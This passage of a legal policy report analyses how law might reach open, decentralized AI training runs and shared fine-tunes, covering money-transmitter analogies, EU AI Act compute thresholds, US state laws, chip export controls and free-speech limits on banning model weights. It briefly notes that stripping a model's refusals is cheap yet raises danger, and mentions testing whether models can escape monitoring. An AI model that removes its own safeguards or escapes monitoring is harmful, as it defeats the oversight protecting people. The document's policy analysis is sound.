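The government replies, in effect, that it prosecutes people for operating services for criminals, not for writing code. It can point to the Blanche memo and to an August 2025 speech by Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the department's criminal division. He said the department would not approve new charges of this kind over truly decentralized software whose makers have no custody or control of users' assets. The prosecutions so far support the government's position, because all of them involved large sums of criminal money. But Blanche described his limits as discretionary, so a later attorney general could withdraw them after programmers have published immutable contracts that they cannot take back.

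### Control over a training run

Most of these rules would not apply to the open training-run case, because training a model is not a financial service. A startup that pays tokens for accepted work is buying a service, not moving money for the public. It would come closer to money transmitting if sponsors sent it cryptocurrency to pass on to participants the sponsors had chosen. But the control tests rely on facts that also exist in a training run, so a legislature could use those facts to decide who should be held responsible for the run.

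The people who hold the network's upgrade keys can change how many reward tokens the run receives, and the startup can change which work earns them. CLARITY's test for trading programs covers a group that acts together, so a similar test for AI would cover all three of Bittensor's key holders. Its test for tokens requires a person or a group under common control, so three independent people might not meet it. Whether Jacob Steeves controlled all three keys, as Sam Dare alleged, could therefore decide the outcome under the token test but would matter little under the trading-program test.

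The startup can also pause the run. The storage company could interrupt it too, but an infrastructure exemption like CLARITY's would sensibly cover that company and participants who only supply computing.

The startup can cut off a contributor by having its validator reject the person's submissions or by withdrawing access to the storage accounts. The contributor can return under a new ID, so this power works better against bad work than against a determined individual. A startup might try to escape a control test by fixing the scoring rules in advance and giving up the power to exclude anyone, but that may leave no way to respond when participants exploit a flaw in the scoring to earn tokens for useless work.

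The tests are weakest when the startup has dissolved and token holders vote on the settings. If the voting rules are transparent and nobody controls the outcome, CLARITY's exemption for voting systems would leave no one with duties, even if the holders voted to train on instructions for making weapons. FATF's test could still cover a large holder with "sufficient influence", but small holders would again be unsure whether they were responsible. A legislature could avoid this by requiring that a responsible person be named before any training run above a certain size starts. The startup would then have to find a replacement before it dissolved.

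Only the bill's token test might apply directly. If the value of the run's token depended on the startup's efforts, and the network was under coordinated control, insiders would face limits on selling the token. These limits might have restricted token sales like Dare's and Steeves's, but they would not affect what the model could do.

### Why AI developers have no license to breach

Section 1960 is useful to prosecutors because other laws require money transmitters to have licenses and register. If a business has not done so, prosecutors can act before anyone proves that it helped a particular criminal. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a general license to train or publish an AI model, so the startup in the open training-run case commits no such offense by starting work without telling anyone, and the person in the shared fine-tune case commits none by posting a model. There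 is also no AI counterpart to the charge on which the jury convicted Storm. Such a law would make it a crime to keep providing a model while knowing that some users commit crimes with it. Prosecutors would instead have to use laws on aiding a specific crime, supporting terrorism or dealing with a sanctioned person.

Under a licensing law for AI, an official could stop an unlicensed run without proving that it was dangerous. But for the same reason, the law would be harsh on people who had done no harm. If it covered anyone who "provides" a model, courts could extend it from the coordinator to the author of general training software, much as they extended "transferring" money to Storm. The licensing agency would also need the authority to decide who does not need a license, and its decisions would have to bind prosecutors.

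Like Lewellen, the developers of a permissionless run could not comply with a duty to identify every participant, because their software collects no names. A legislature might accept that consequence for very large runs, but the duty would be much harder to justify for fine-tuning, which thousands of people do at home for ordinary purposes.

A control test would also achieve little in the shared fine-tune case, because the person who posted the model has no power over most of the copies. Existing financial rules are more useful there, since they generally require the company that handles the donations to know whom it pays.

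## AI statutes and chip rules: who counts as a developer

Legislators have begun to require AI developers to document, test and report, but they have not gone as far as licensing training. Whether someone has these duties usually depends on how the law defines a "provider" or "developer" and on how many arithmetic operations the training took. Rules on chips and cloud computing instead bind the companies that supply computing power, so officials can apply these rules without knowing who is training what.

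### The provider under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, places duties on the provider. A provider is any "natural or legal person, public authority, agency or other body" that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. One person working alone can be a provider, even if they are outside the EU and give the model away. "Other body" may also cover a group that never registered. But the supply must be part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist may fall outside the act.

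The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, which alone enforces this chapter, reads the definition. They are not binding, because only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. Under the guidelines, someone who develops a model and uploads it to a sharing site is the provider, and the site is not. When a consortium has various people develop a model for it, the provider is usually the coordinator but may be the consortium itself, depending on the facts.

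In the open training-run case, the startup chooses the data and releases the weights, so it would be the provider. If the startup has dissolved and token holders vote on the settings, the group itself is the most likely provider. The guidelines do not explain who would write the documents or pay a fine in that case. Participants who only supply computing power are unlikely to be providers, because they do not release the model under their own names.

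Every provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. If the model presents "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattacks.

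Providers of open-source models do not have to keep documentation, inform other companies or appoint a representative, unless the model presents systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, a provider must publish the weights and basic information about the model, charge nothing for it, and let anyone use, change and pass it on. A license does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires services with very many users to ask for separate permission. The European Commission does accept proportionate safety restrictions.

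The startup would probably qualify because nobody pays for the model, although the network pays participants. It would still need the copyright policy and the data summary. The summary could be difficult to write for a model like Teutonic I, which participants trained on data they chose themselves.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. These powers work better against a startup with an office than against a pseudonymous uploader, and a recall can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

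### Covenant-72B and the thresholds

The Commission chose training computation as a simple test for which models are general-purpose because developers can estimate it fairly easily. A model probably qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. This is only an indication, since a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even at 10²⁴ operations. The act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations.

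For Covenant-72B, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives:

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

| Threshold | Legal effect | Position of Covenant-72B | When open runs would reach it if they grew 20-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³, EU guidelines | Basic duties for general-purpose models | About 5 times above | Already passed |
| 10²⁵, EU AI Act | Presumption of systemic risk | About 20 times below | Spring 2027 |
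| 10²⁶, California's SB 53 | Duties for frontier models | About 200 times below | Around the end of 2027 |

The dates in the table are projections from Covenant-72B's release in March 2026, based on the growth rate that Epoch AI measured up to 2025. They are probably too early, because Epoch AI doubts that anyone would pay for such growth.

The estimate is good enough for these comparisons, since the European Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. Whether the submissions that Covenant's validator rejected count may depend on the threshold. For the 10²³ threshold, only computation that directly updates the model counts. For the 10²⁵ threshold, a developer who generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best ten must count the computation used to generate all 100, and the Commission might treat rejected submissions the same way. Counting them would raise Covenant-72B's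 total by less than half, but it could matter for a run close to the threshold.

A provider that expects its model to pass 10²⁵ operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, even if training has not finished. If the startup complied, the EU would learn of a very large open run while someone could still stop it. A run the size of Covenant-72B does not trigger this notice, and the startup's duties begin only when it releases the model in the EU. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, but this is of little use against an unfinished model.

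### The one-third line for fine-tuning

The AI Act does not specify when someone who changes a model becomes the provider of a new one. In the Commission's view, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. According to its guidelines, a sign of such an effect is that the change used more than a third as much computation as training the original model did. The new provider's documentation, copyright policy and data summary then need to cover only the change.

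A typical fine-tune falls far below this line. Suppose the poster in the shared fine-tune case starts from a model with 27 billion parameters, which its publisher trained on 10 trillion tokens. By the same formula, the original training took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and a third of that is 5.4 × 10²³. The poster trains on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, three times over. That is 15 million tokens and about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, so the line is some 220,000 times higher. A larger model would not change this ratio, because both operation counts are proportional to the number of parameters. The poster would have to train on more than 3 trillion tokens to become a provider.

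If the poster cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original model took, the guidelines use a third of the legal threshold instead. For an ordinary model that is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, which would take a home GPU more than ten years at 100 trillion operations a second.

The European Commission intended this result, and its *General FAQ* confirms that fine-tuners become providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The weakness of a computation criterion is that it doesn't measure how a modification changes the model. Removing a model's refusals takes very little computation, yet it can make the model far more dangerous than extensive further training on ordinary text would. The Commission could argue that such a change significantly affects systemic risk despite its small size, but it would then be departing from its own criterion and asking a hobbyist to carry out the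 risk assessments of a large laboratory.

The one-third threshold is also awkward to apply to models that many people improve in turn, such as Teutonic I. Most participants in the Teutonic I contest probably used far less than a third of the computation already spent. If each was an independent modifier, almost none became a provider. But the guidelines treat further development on a provider's behalf as part of the same model, so a regulator would try to show that the participants were working on behalf of whoever ran the contest.

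### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to a "frontier developer", which it defines as a person who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations. "Person" includes individuals, companies, partnerships, associations and any other "group of persons acting in concert". This wording avoids much of the argument over whether a DAO is a legal entity. It could cover the startup together with its participants, or token holders who vote for a common plan, but it does not specify which of them must file the reports.

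SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework, and only they face the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. An open run would have to be 200 times larger than Covenant-72B to come under the law.

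SB 53 also does not treat someone who briefly fine-tunes an existing frontier model as a frontier developer. A developer's later fine-tuning counts toward the 10²⁶ total, but a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or plan to use, that much computation themselves.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its duties begin in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

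None of the three main federal proposals had become law by December 4, 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

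Approval before release is the most promising of these ideas for open weights, because it applies while one company still holds the only copy. But in an open run like Covenant-72B, each participant holds the whole model before its official release. Evaluators could work at the startup's office, but a network run by its token holders has no office.

Any threshold also determines how many small developers must pay for compliance. David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected in November to a proposed safety cutoff of 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said the cutoff was about 100 times below the level of leading models and could give better-funded laboratories an advantage.

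### Why computing power is a weakening measure

Four days after Sacks spoke, new figures suggested that strong models can need far fewer than the 10²⁷ operations he had in mind. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gives data on how the company's models had improved. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's definition of a frontier model therefore excludes most of Anthropic's 2026 models, though the company would still be a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeded the threshold.

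Kaplan attributes the efficiency to better algorithms. Reinforcement learning also makes a model's ability depend less on pretraining, the first stage, in which it learns to predict text. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

On the forum LessWrong, backslashN called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking computing power (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" leaves room for exceptions and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more. He guessed that building a model as capable as Claude Fable 5.0 would still take about 10²⁶ operations, even with the latest methods. If he is right, California's threshold still covers the most capable models, but only narrowly.

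A legislature cannot easily fix this by moving the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that a fixed threshold covers more small developers as computing gets cheaper. If lawmakers raise it to spare them, they also exempt models that reach the same abilities with less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that some researchers want the EU to raise its threshold to 10²⁶. That would relieve small developers, but it would also remove the presumption of systemic risk from most of the 2026 Claude models.

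Enforcement is a separate weakness. Ansari finds that governments rely on the figures developers report and have no independent technical way to check them. Spreading training over many sites makes thresholds harder to enforce, as Kryś and colleagues also warn.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A validator like Covenant's could report this figure during an open run, but the figure depends on the test text, so a regulator would have to prescribe which text to use. Kaplan objects that pretraining loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. Kaplan proposes combining tests of finished models with checks on whether the models can escape monitoring and on how much AI contributes to developing new systems.

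The best argument for compute thresholds is that a developer can estimate how much compute a model will use before training starts, whereas capability tests need a model to test. The Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and keeps its power to designate models below the threshold for that reason. A threshold is a reasonable way to decide which developers must answer questions first, but a model below it may still be harmful.

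### Acting on the supply of chips

Export controls do not depend on how a developer is defined. A company that wants to send an advanced AI chip to a restricted country needs a license from the US Commerce Department, regardless of who will use the chip or for what model. These rules have restricted sales to China since October 2022, and they also cover some chipmaking machines.

Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain useful, because training methods that reduce communication do not reduce the number of operations. They suggest that governments also look at the networking equipment inside each machine and the speed of its memory. In the open training-run case, each participant needs the kind of advanced chips that these controls target, so a restriction could exclude people in some countries before the startup wrote any software. The same restriction would have no effect in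 the shared fine-tune case, which needs one ordinary GPU.

Controls on chip sales are much less effective once a chip is in use. Ansari points out that they depend on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when someone diverts it through a third country, and stop restricted users from renting equivalent computing power, but the controls don't provide any of these abilities. Chips that count their own operations might eventually help, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy in sufficient numbers.

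A US rule on rented computing power took effect on November 19, 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licenses for advanced AI chips used in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Because the rule selects customers by nationality rather than by what they are training, a Chinese participant in an open run could lose its rented chips even if no official had heard of the run. The same criterion makes the rule crude, since it does not cover an American who trains something dangerous on chips in Texas.

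### Identifying cloud customers

A more targeted approach is to make cloud companies identify customers who rent a lot of computing power, much as banks identify account holders. According to Ansari, a company might have to record the customer's identity, ultimate owners and key staff, and the purpose of the work. President Biden's 2023 order on AI called for identity checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

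The main objection is privacy. A leaked list of who trains large models, and why, would reveal trade secrets. A government could also use the list against researchers or political groups it disliked. In a permissionless run, people who joined under a pseudonymous ID because they wanted anonymity would lose it as soon as they rented chips from an account that identified them.

Supporters reply that cloud companies already hold most of this information, because they bill customers and look for fraud. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that companies count only the chip-hours a customer uses and issue a warning near a set limit, without looking at the customer's data or code. Such a limit would mostly affect businesses and could exempt ordinary fine-tuning.

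These replies are persuasive about content but weaker about identity, because keeping a customer's name for billing is different from having to give it to the state. The limit could also fall over time. A legislature could borrow the safeguards that the EU Court of Justice required for France's HADOPI scheme. Cloud companies would then store names separately, and an official would need outside approval to link a name to a training run.

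Hyperdimensional objects more broadly that attempts to control AI development may drive much of it out of sight, as the war on drugs did with the drug trade. That is a real risk with people who have something to hide, but less likely with a startup like Covenant AI, which needs publicity to attract participants and investors. Even if no one hid, customer checks would identify only some participants in an open run, because cloud records do not cover people who own their machines.

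### Withdrawn models and published weights

In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models instead of chips. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12 the department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. An executive order in June had set up a voluntary framework for government access to new models and had disclaimed any licensing requirement. But after seeing a competitor lose its best products for almost three weeks, other developers have good reason to treat the government's requests as requirements.

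The Commerce Department could remove the models because customers reached them through servers that Anthropic controlled. Nobody has that power over published weights, and US export rules generally don't apply to them or to other public software. A January 2025 rule would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but it exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

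The exemption makes practical sense because a license requirement cannot keep foreigners from getting a file they can already download, but it can stop law-abiding Americans from sharing their improvements. The exemption also gives developers a reason to publish their weights, much as the makers of Tornado Cash benefited in *Van Loon* from having given up control. A company that fears an order like the one against Anthropic could exempt its model by releasing the weights first.

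The status of a model during an open run is less certain. The startup has not formally published the unfinished weights, and it sends them to participants whose nationality it does not know, which would normally raise export questions. The startup could argue that the weights are already public because anyone with suitable machines may join and obtain a copy. The Commerce Department could reply that requiring participants to own eight expensive chips restricts access.

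The department could also narrow the exemption. It did so in 2020 for files that a machine can use to make a gun, which require a license even if someone has posted them online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would apply to both the startup and the person who posted the weights in the shared fine-tune case, and both could challenge it as a restriction on speech.

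## Free-speech limits on rules about publishing code and model weights

A US court challenge to an export license requirement for dangerous model weights would probably rely on the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The amendment binds federal agencies and the states but not private companies, so a sharing site may delete a model for any reason. US courts have decided cases about encryption programs, DVD software and gun design files, but they have not yet settled whether published weights are speech. Much of what a government could do about open models depends on the answer.

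### What a judge asks about a rule

A judge first asks whether the rule restricts speech. The First Amendment covers music, films and flag burning as well as words, but not everything that conveys information. The legal scholar Orin Kerr gave the example of robbing a bank, which is the most instructive way to teach someone how to rob one, but the Constitution does not protect it.

If the rule restricts speech, the judge asks whether it targets a message. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives the example of a ban on cannabis images in public service announcements, which is "content-based" because it depends on what the announcement shows. A ban on all televised announcements after 10 p.m. would be "content-neutral". For software, a judge asks whether the government objects to what a person can learn from the code or to what the code makes a computer do.

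A law can punish people after they publish something or stop them from publishing it at all. Lawyers call the second kind a prior restraint. Courts are most hostile to direct orders against publication. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. According to Mark and Scher, the government can stop a publication only by showing that the publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin found the danger great enough to stop The Progressive magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information.

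A licensing system is a milder prior restraint. It can be constitutional if it has clear standards, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal.

Finally, the judge decides how good a reason the government needs. A content-based rule faces strict scrutiny, so it must serve a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than that interest requires. A content-neutral rule faces intermediate scrutiny, which requires only an important interest and a reasonable fit. Governments usually lose under strict scrutiny and often win under intermediate scrutiny, so the outcome of a case about code can depend on whether the judge thinks the rule targets the code's message or its function.

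### Encryption programs and DVDs

In the 1990s, US export rules treated encryption software much like a weapon. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, recounts how Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, asked the State Department for permission to share his encryption program, Snuffle. The department refused permission for both the program and an academic paper describing it.

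In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled for Bernstein. The majority held that cryptographers use source code, which programmers write and read, to express ideas, as mathematicians use equations, and that the license requirement was an unlawful prior restraint. It gave no opinion on object code, the version that a computer runs. The court then withdrew the ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its encryption rules and the rehearing never took place. The appeals ruling therefore has no legal force, although *Bernstein* is famous for the slogan "code is speech".

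Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption programs on his website. As the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) explains, the Sixth Circuit held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. The court compared code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. In its view, a program's function matters only later, when a judge applies intermediate scrutiny. By then the government had changed the rules, and the court sent the case back without deciding whether the old or new version was constitutional.

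*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs, which Eric Corley, the publisher of a hacker magazine, had posted. The Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech, because a programmer can learn from either. But it upheld the federal ban on distributing the program because the ban targeted only the program's ability to decrypt films. Judge Failla drew a similar distinction when she rejected Roman Storm's free-speech defense of Tornado Cash.

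### Files for printing a gun

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing gun parts and a plastic pistol without a serial number. In 2013 the State Department, citing its arms-export rules, told the company to take the files down. Three years later the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend those rules while the company's lawsuit continued, partly because nobody can recall files once they are online. The judges did not decide whether the files were speech. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to CertPool's docket page for *Defense Distributed v. Department of State*.

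The department settled in 2018, which again left the question open. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (Richmond Journal of Law & Technology, 2026), New Jersey's attorney general then ordered the company to stop, and the state's legislature made it a crime to give code for printing guns to residents who aren't licensed manufacturers.

On February 12, 2026, a unanimous three-judge Third Circuit panel rejected the company's challenge to the New Jersey law. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent. Anyone claiming protection must show that the restricted use of the code communicates ideas. A judge then considers what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, how people use the code, and what it conveys. Krause noted that a law against ransomware is not unconstitutional just because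 ransomware is code. She also cited a case that compared an aeronautical chart to a compass, because pilots use it as a tool, and distinguished it from a book about mushrooms.

Defense Distributed lost because its complaint did not explain which files could program a printer or what ideas they expressed. The trial judge had offered the company a chance to add these details, but it declined. The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech, or whether New Jersey's law is a prior restraint.

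Defense Distributed has petitioned the Supreme Court to resolve a conflict between the Third and Sixth Circuits. Under *Junger*, a judge considers the code's function only after finding that the First Amendment applies, when weighing the government's reasons. The Third Circuit considers function first, so a publisher can lose before the government has to justify anything. According to the docket for the Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25, and the petition was still pending in early December. The company also says its files "do not self-execute" because a user needs other software and a machine, which is also true of model weights.

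### The argument over weights

The lawyer Michel Paradis makes the most developed case for protection in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (2024). He argues that a language model's weights are data representing a body of human speech, which the model's makers selected and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that presenting a curated collection of other people's speech is expressive. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give very different answers from one trained on MSNBC's. Paradis argues that weights can be protected even though people can't read them, since people can't read the marks on a CD either. He concludes that laws aimed at the size, development or release of language models should face strict scrutiny.

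The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, also thinks the First Amendment limits rules on open models. CDT (2024) told a federal agency that the government may need to tailor such rules to comply with the amendment. The group also led a joint comment, quoted by Rozenshtein, warning that export controls on weights might "unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue".

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, replies that people publish source code partly for others to read, but publish weights for computers to run. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the source code of a toy model, but even an expert learns nothing from looking at its weights. Borrowing another of Kerr's examples, he argues that a new padlock is not speech, even if handing it over is the best way to explain it.

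Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024), in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, add that no human writes the weights. They see models as tools for expression, which get weaker protection than expression itself. They compare a safety rule to a ban on fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, likewise describe sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher agree about weights but think that training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, are probably protected.

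Paradis answers the point about readability well, but *Corley* is a problem for his argument. The Second Circuit treated even object code as speech and still upheld the ban because of what the program did. A government that can show that a model helps people build weapons might therefore win even if the weights are speech. Paradis's opponents, however, underrate the people who study weights directly to learn how a model works. Under the Third Circuit's test, someone who shares weights with such researchers has a stronger claim than someone who offers them to people who only want to run the model.

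Rozenshtein also concedes that a ban on weights could violate users' rights, just as a ban on selling a video game would, even though nobody reads the game's object code. He thinks this rarely matters because most people use models on a company's servers. His argument is weaker for a novelist or security tester who needs a model the company would not offer.

### Speech by a machine

A rule about weights often depends on what the model would produce, so judges may have to decide whether AI output is speech. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character.AI proceed over the suicide of her teenage son, who had used its chatbot. The judge wrote that the defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) calls this conclusion contrary to law and logic. In the group's *AI Outputs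 Are Protected by the First Amendment* (2026), Barthold argues that most current AI proposals, such as bans on AI companions for minors, are content-based and would fail strict scrutiny.

Salib takes the opposite view in a law review article, arguing that no one is communicating when a model produces text. Mark and Scher take a position between the two. They think courts will protect a model's output both as the user's speech and because the audience has a right to receive it, but will not give the model rights of its own.

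If a legislature writes a safety test that fails a model for giving instructions for a biological weapon, a judge could call the test content-based because it examines text. The government would probably have a compelling interest in that case, but not if the test covered political opinions. Even Salib and his co-authors say that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticize the government.

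### Proportionality in Europe

European judges put less weight on whether something counts as speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas", and the European Court of Human Rights applies it to how information is transmitted as well as to the content. A government may restrict this freedom if the law allows it, the aim is legitimate, and the restriction is "necessary in a democratic society". In practice, the court asks whether the restriction is proportionate to its aim. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar test and separately protects scientific research.

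The closest European precedent is a 2013 decision about The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site. Two of its founders complained that their Swedish convictions for helping users infringe copyright violated Article 10. The court accepted that running the site was an exercise of free expression, but found the convictions proportionate because Sweden also had to protect copyright owners. The court would probably treat model weights similarly, accepting that Article 10 applies and then balancing the danger of publishing them against the loss that restrictions would cause researchers and ordinary users.

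The European court does not forbid prior restraints but says they call for "the most careful scrutiny". A European government therefore has more freedom than an American one to stop a publication, but it must still show why a narrower measure would not be enough. The Palestine Action case shows how much this balance can depend on whether a judge trusts a minister's assessment of the risk.

### Three rules compared

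A legislature might consider banning the posting of a named model, requiring registration before a large training run, and penalizing anyone who helps a particular person misuse a model. All three rules could reduce the same danger, but American courts would treat them differently.

| Question | Ban on posting a named model | Duty to register a training run | Penalty for helping a particular person |
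|---|---|---|---|
| Does it restrict speech? | Disputed | Mainly by requiring the developer to disclose facts | Sometimes, but speech that is part of a crime has little protection |
| Message or function? | Function, if the government can prove a dangerous ability | Function, if the only criterion is computing power | The help given to a wrongdoer |
| Does it stop publication in advance? | Yes | Not unless officials can refuse or delay | No |
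| What must the government show? | Possibly irreparable damage, and at least an important interest | Probably a reasonable need for the facts | The elements of the crime, including knowledge or intent |

The Commerce Department's June 2026 order against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the closest thing so far to a ban on a named model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the department can privately inform a company that it needs a license. The department had used this power fairly often for chip exports to China, but never so broadly. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model on a company's servers counts as an export. It also notes that the export exemption for published software, like the Berman amendment in sanctions law, reflects First Amendment values.

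Courts had little chance to rule on the order before the department lifted it. Anthropic cooperated instead of suing, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Legion Legaltech, a customer, sued and argued, among other things, that the models are informational materials.

A ban on posting open weights would be easier to challenge in court than that order, because it would stop a publication, not just a service. If a court considered the weights speech, the government might have to meet the Pentagon Papers standard. Naming one model also invites suspicion that officials dislike its maker or its opinions. Just Security reports such speculation about Anthropic, which the Department of War had labeled a supply-chain risk in February. Mark and Scher suggest that *Holder* would help the government because it upheld a limit on speech without requiring proof of an imminent attack. But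 that limit did not cover independent speech, so *Holder* offers less support for a ban on posting a file publicly.

A ban on a Chinese model would also affect Americans who want to use it. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, notes that many US startups rely on Chinese models. Users could challenge a ban by citing a 1965 Supreme Court ruling that protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad.

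In the shared fine-tune case, a judge may doubt that a ban serves its purpose when many copies already exist. In the open training-run case, a ban before release would avoid that objection, but the government would have weaker evidence of danger. Paradis's argument about curation could help the person who posted the fine-tune if they had chosen one writer's essays to convey a point of view, but it would help much less if they had only removed the model's refusals.

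A registration duty is easier for the government to defend because it leaves people free to publish. If the duty applies above a certain amount of computing, it treats a model trained on poetry the same as one trained on chemistry papers. Paradis would object that a limit based on size still burdens the creation of speech, but filing a form is a light burden. A more serious objection is that the government has limited power to compel speech, even when the speech is purely factual.

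Elon Musk's company xAI has raised that objection to AB 2013, a California law that requires developers to disclose information about their training data. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), also published by LawAI, reports that Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law in March 2026 but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. The company has appealed. The startup in the open training-run case would have a weaker claim if it only had to give an agency its name, the size of the run and an emergency contact. But if the agency could refuse or delay registration, the duty would become a licensing system and would need the safeguards that courts require of one.

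Punishing someone for helping a particular person misuse a model is the least open to a free-speech challenge. Prosecutors act after the fact and must prove what the defendant knew or intended, and everyone else can keep publishing. Salib and colleagues note that the Supreme Court has long allowed limits on speech that is integral to a crime. Paradis accepts that courts have let governments punish people for spreading instructions for making illegal drugs or committing murder for hire. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a known fraudster would have little basis for claiming that the law suppresses an idea.

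The penalty would lose this advantage if a legislature defined "helping" too broadly. If a law punished people who only suspected that some stranger would misuse the model they posted, it would deter people from posting any model with a dangerous use, and judges would have reason to treat it much like a ban on publication.
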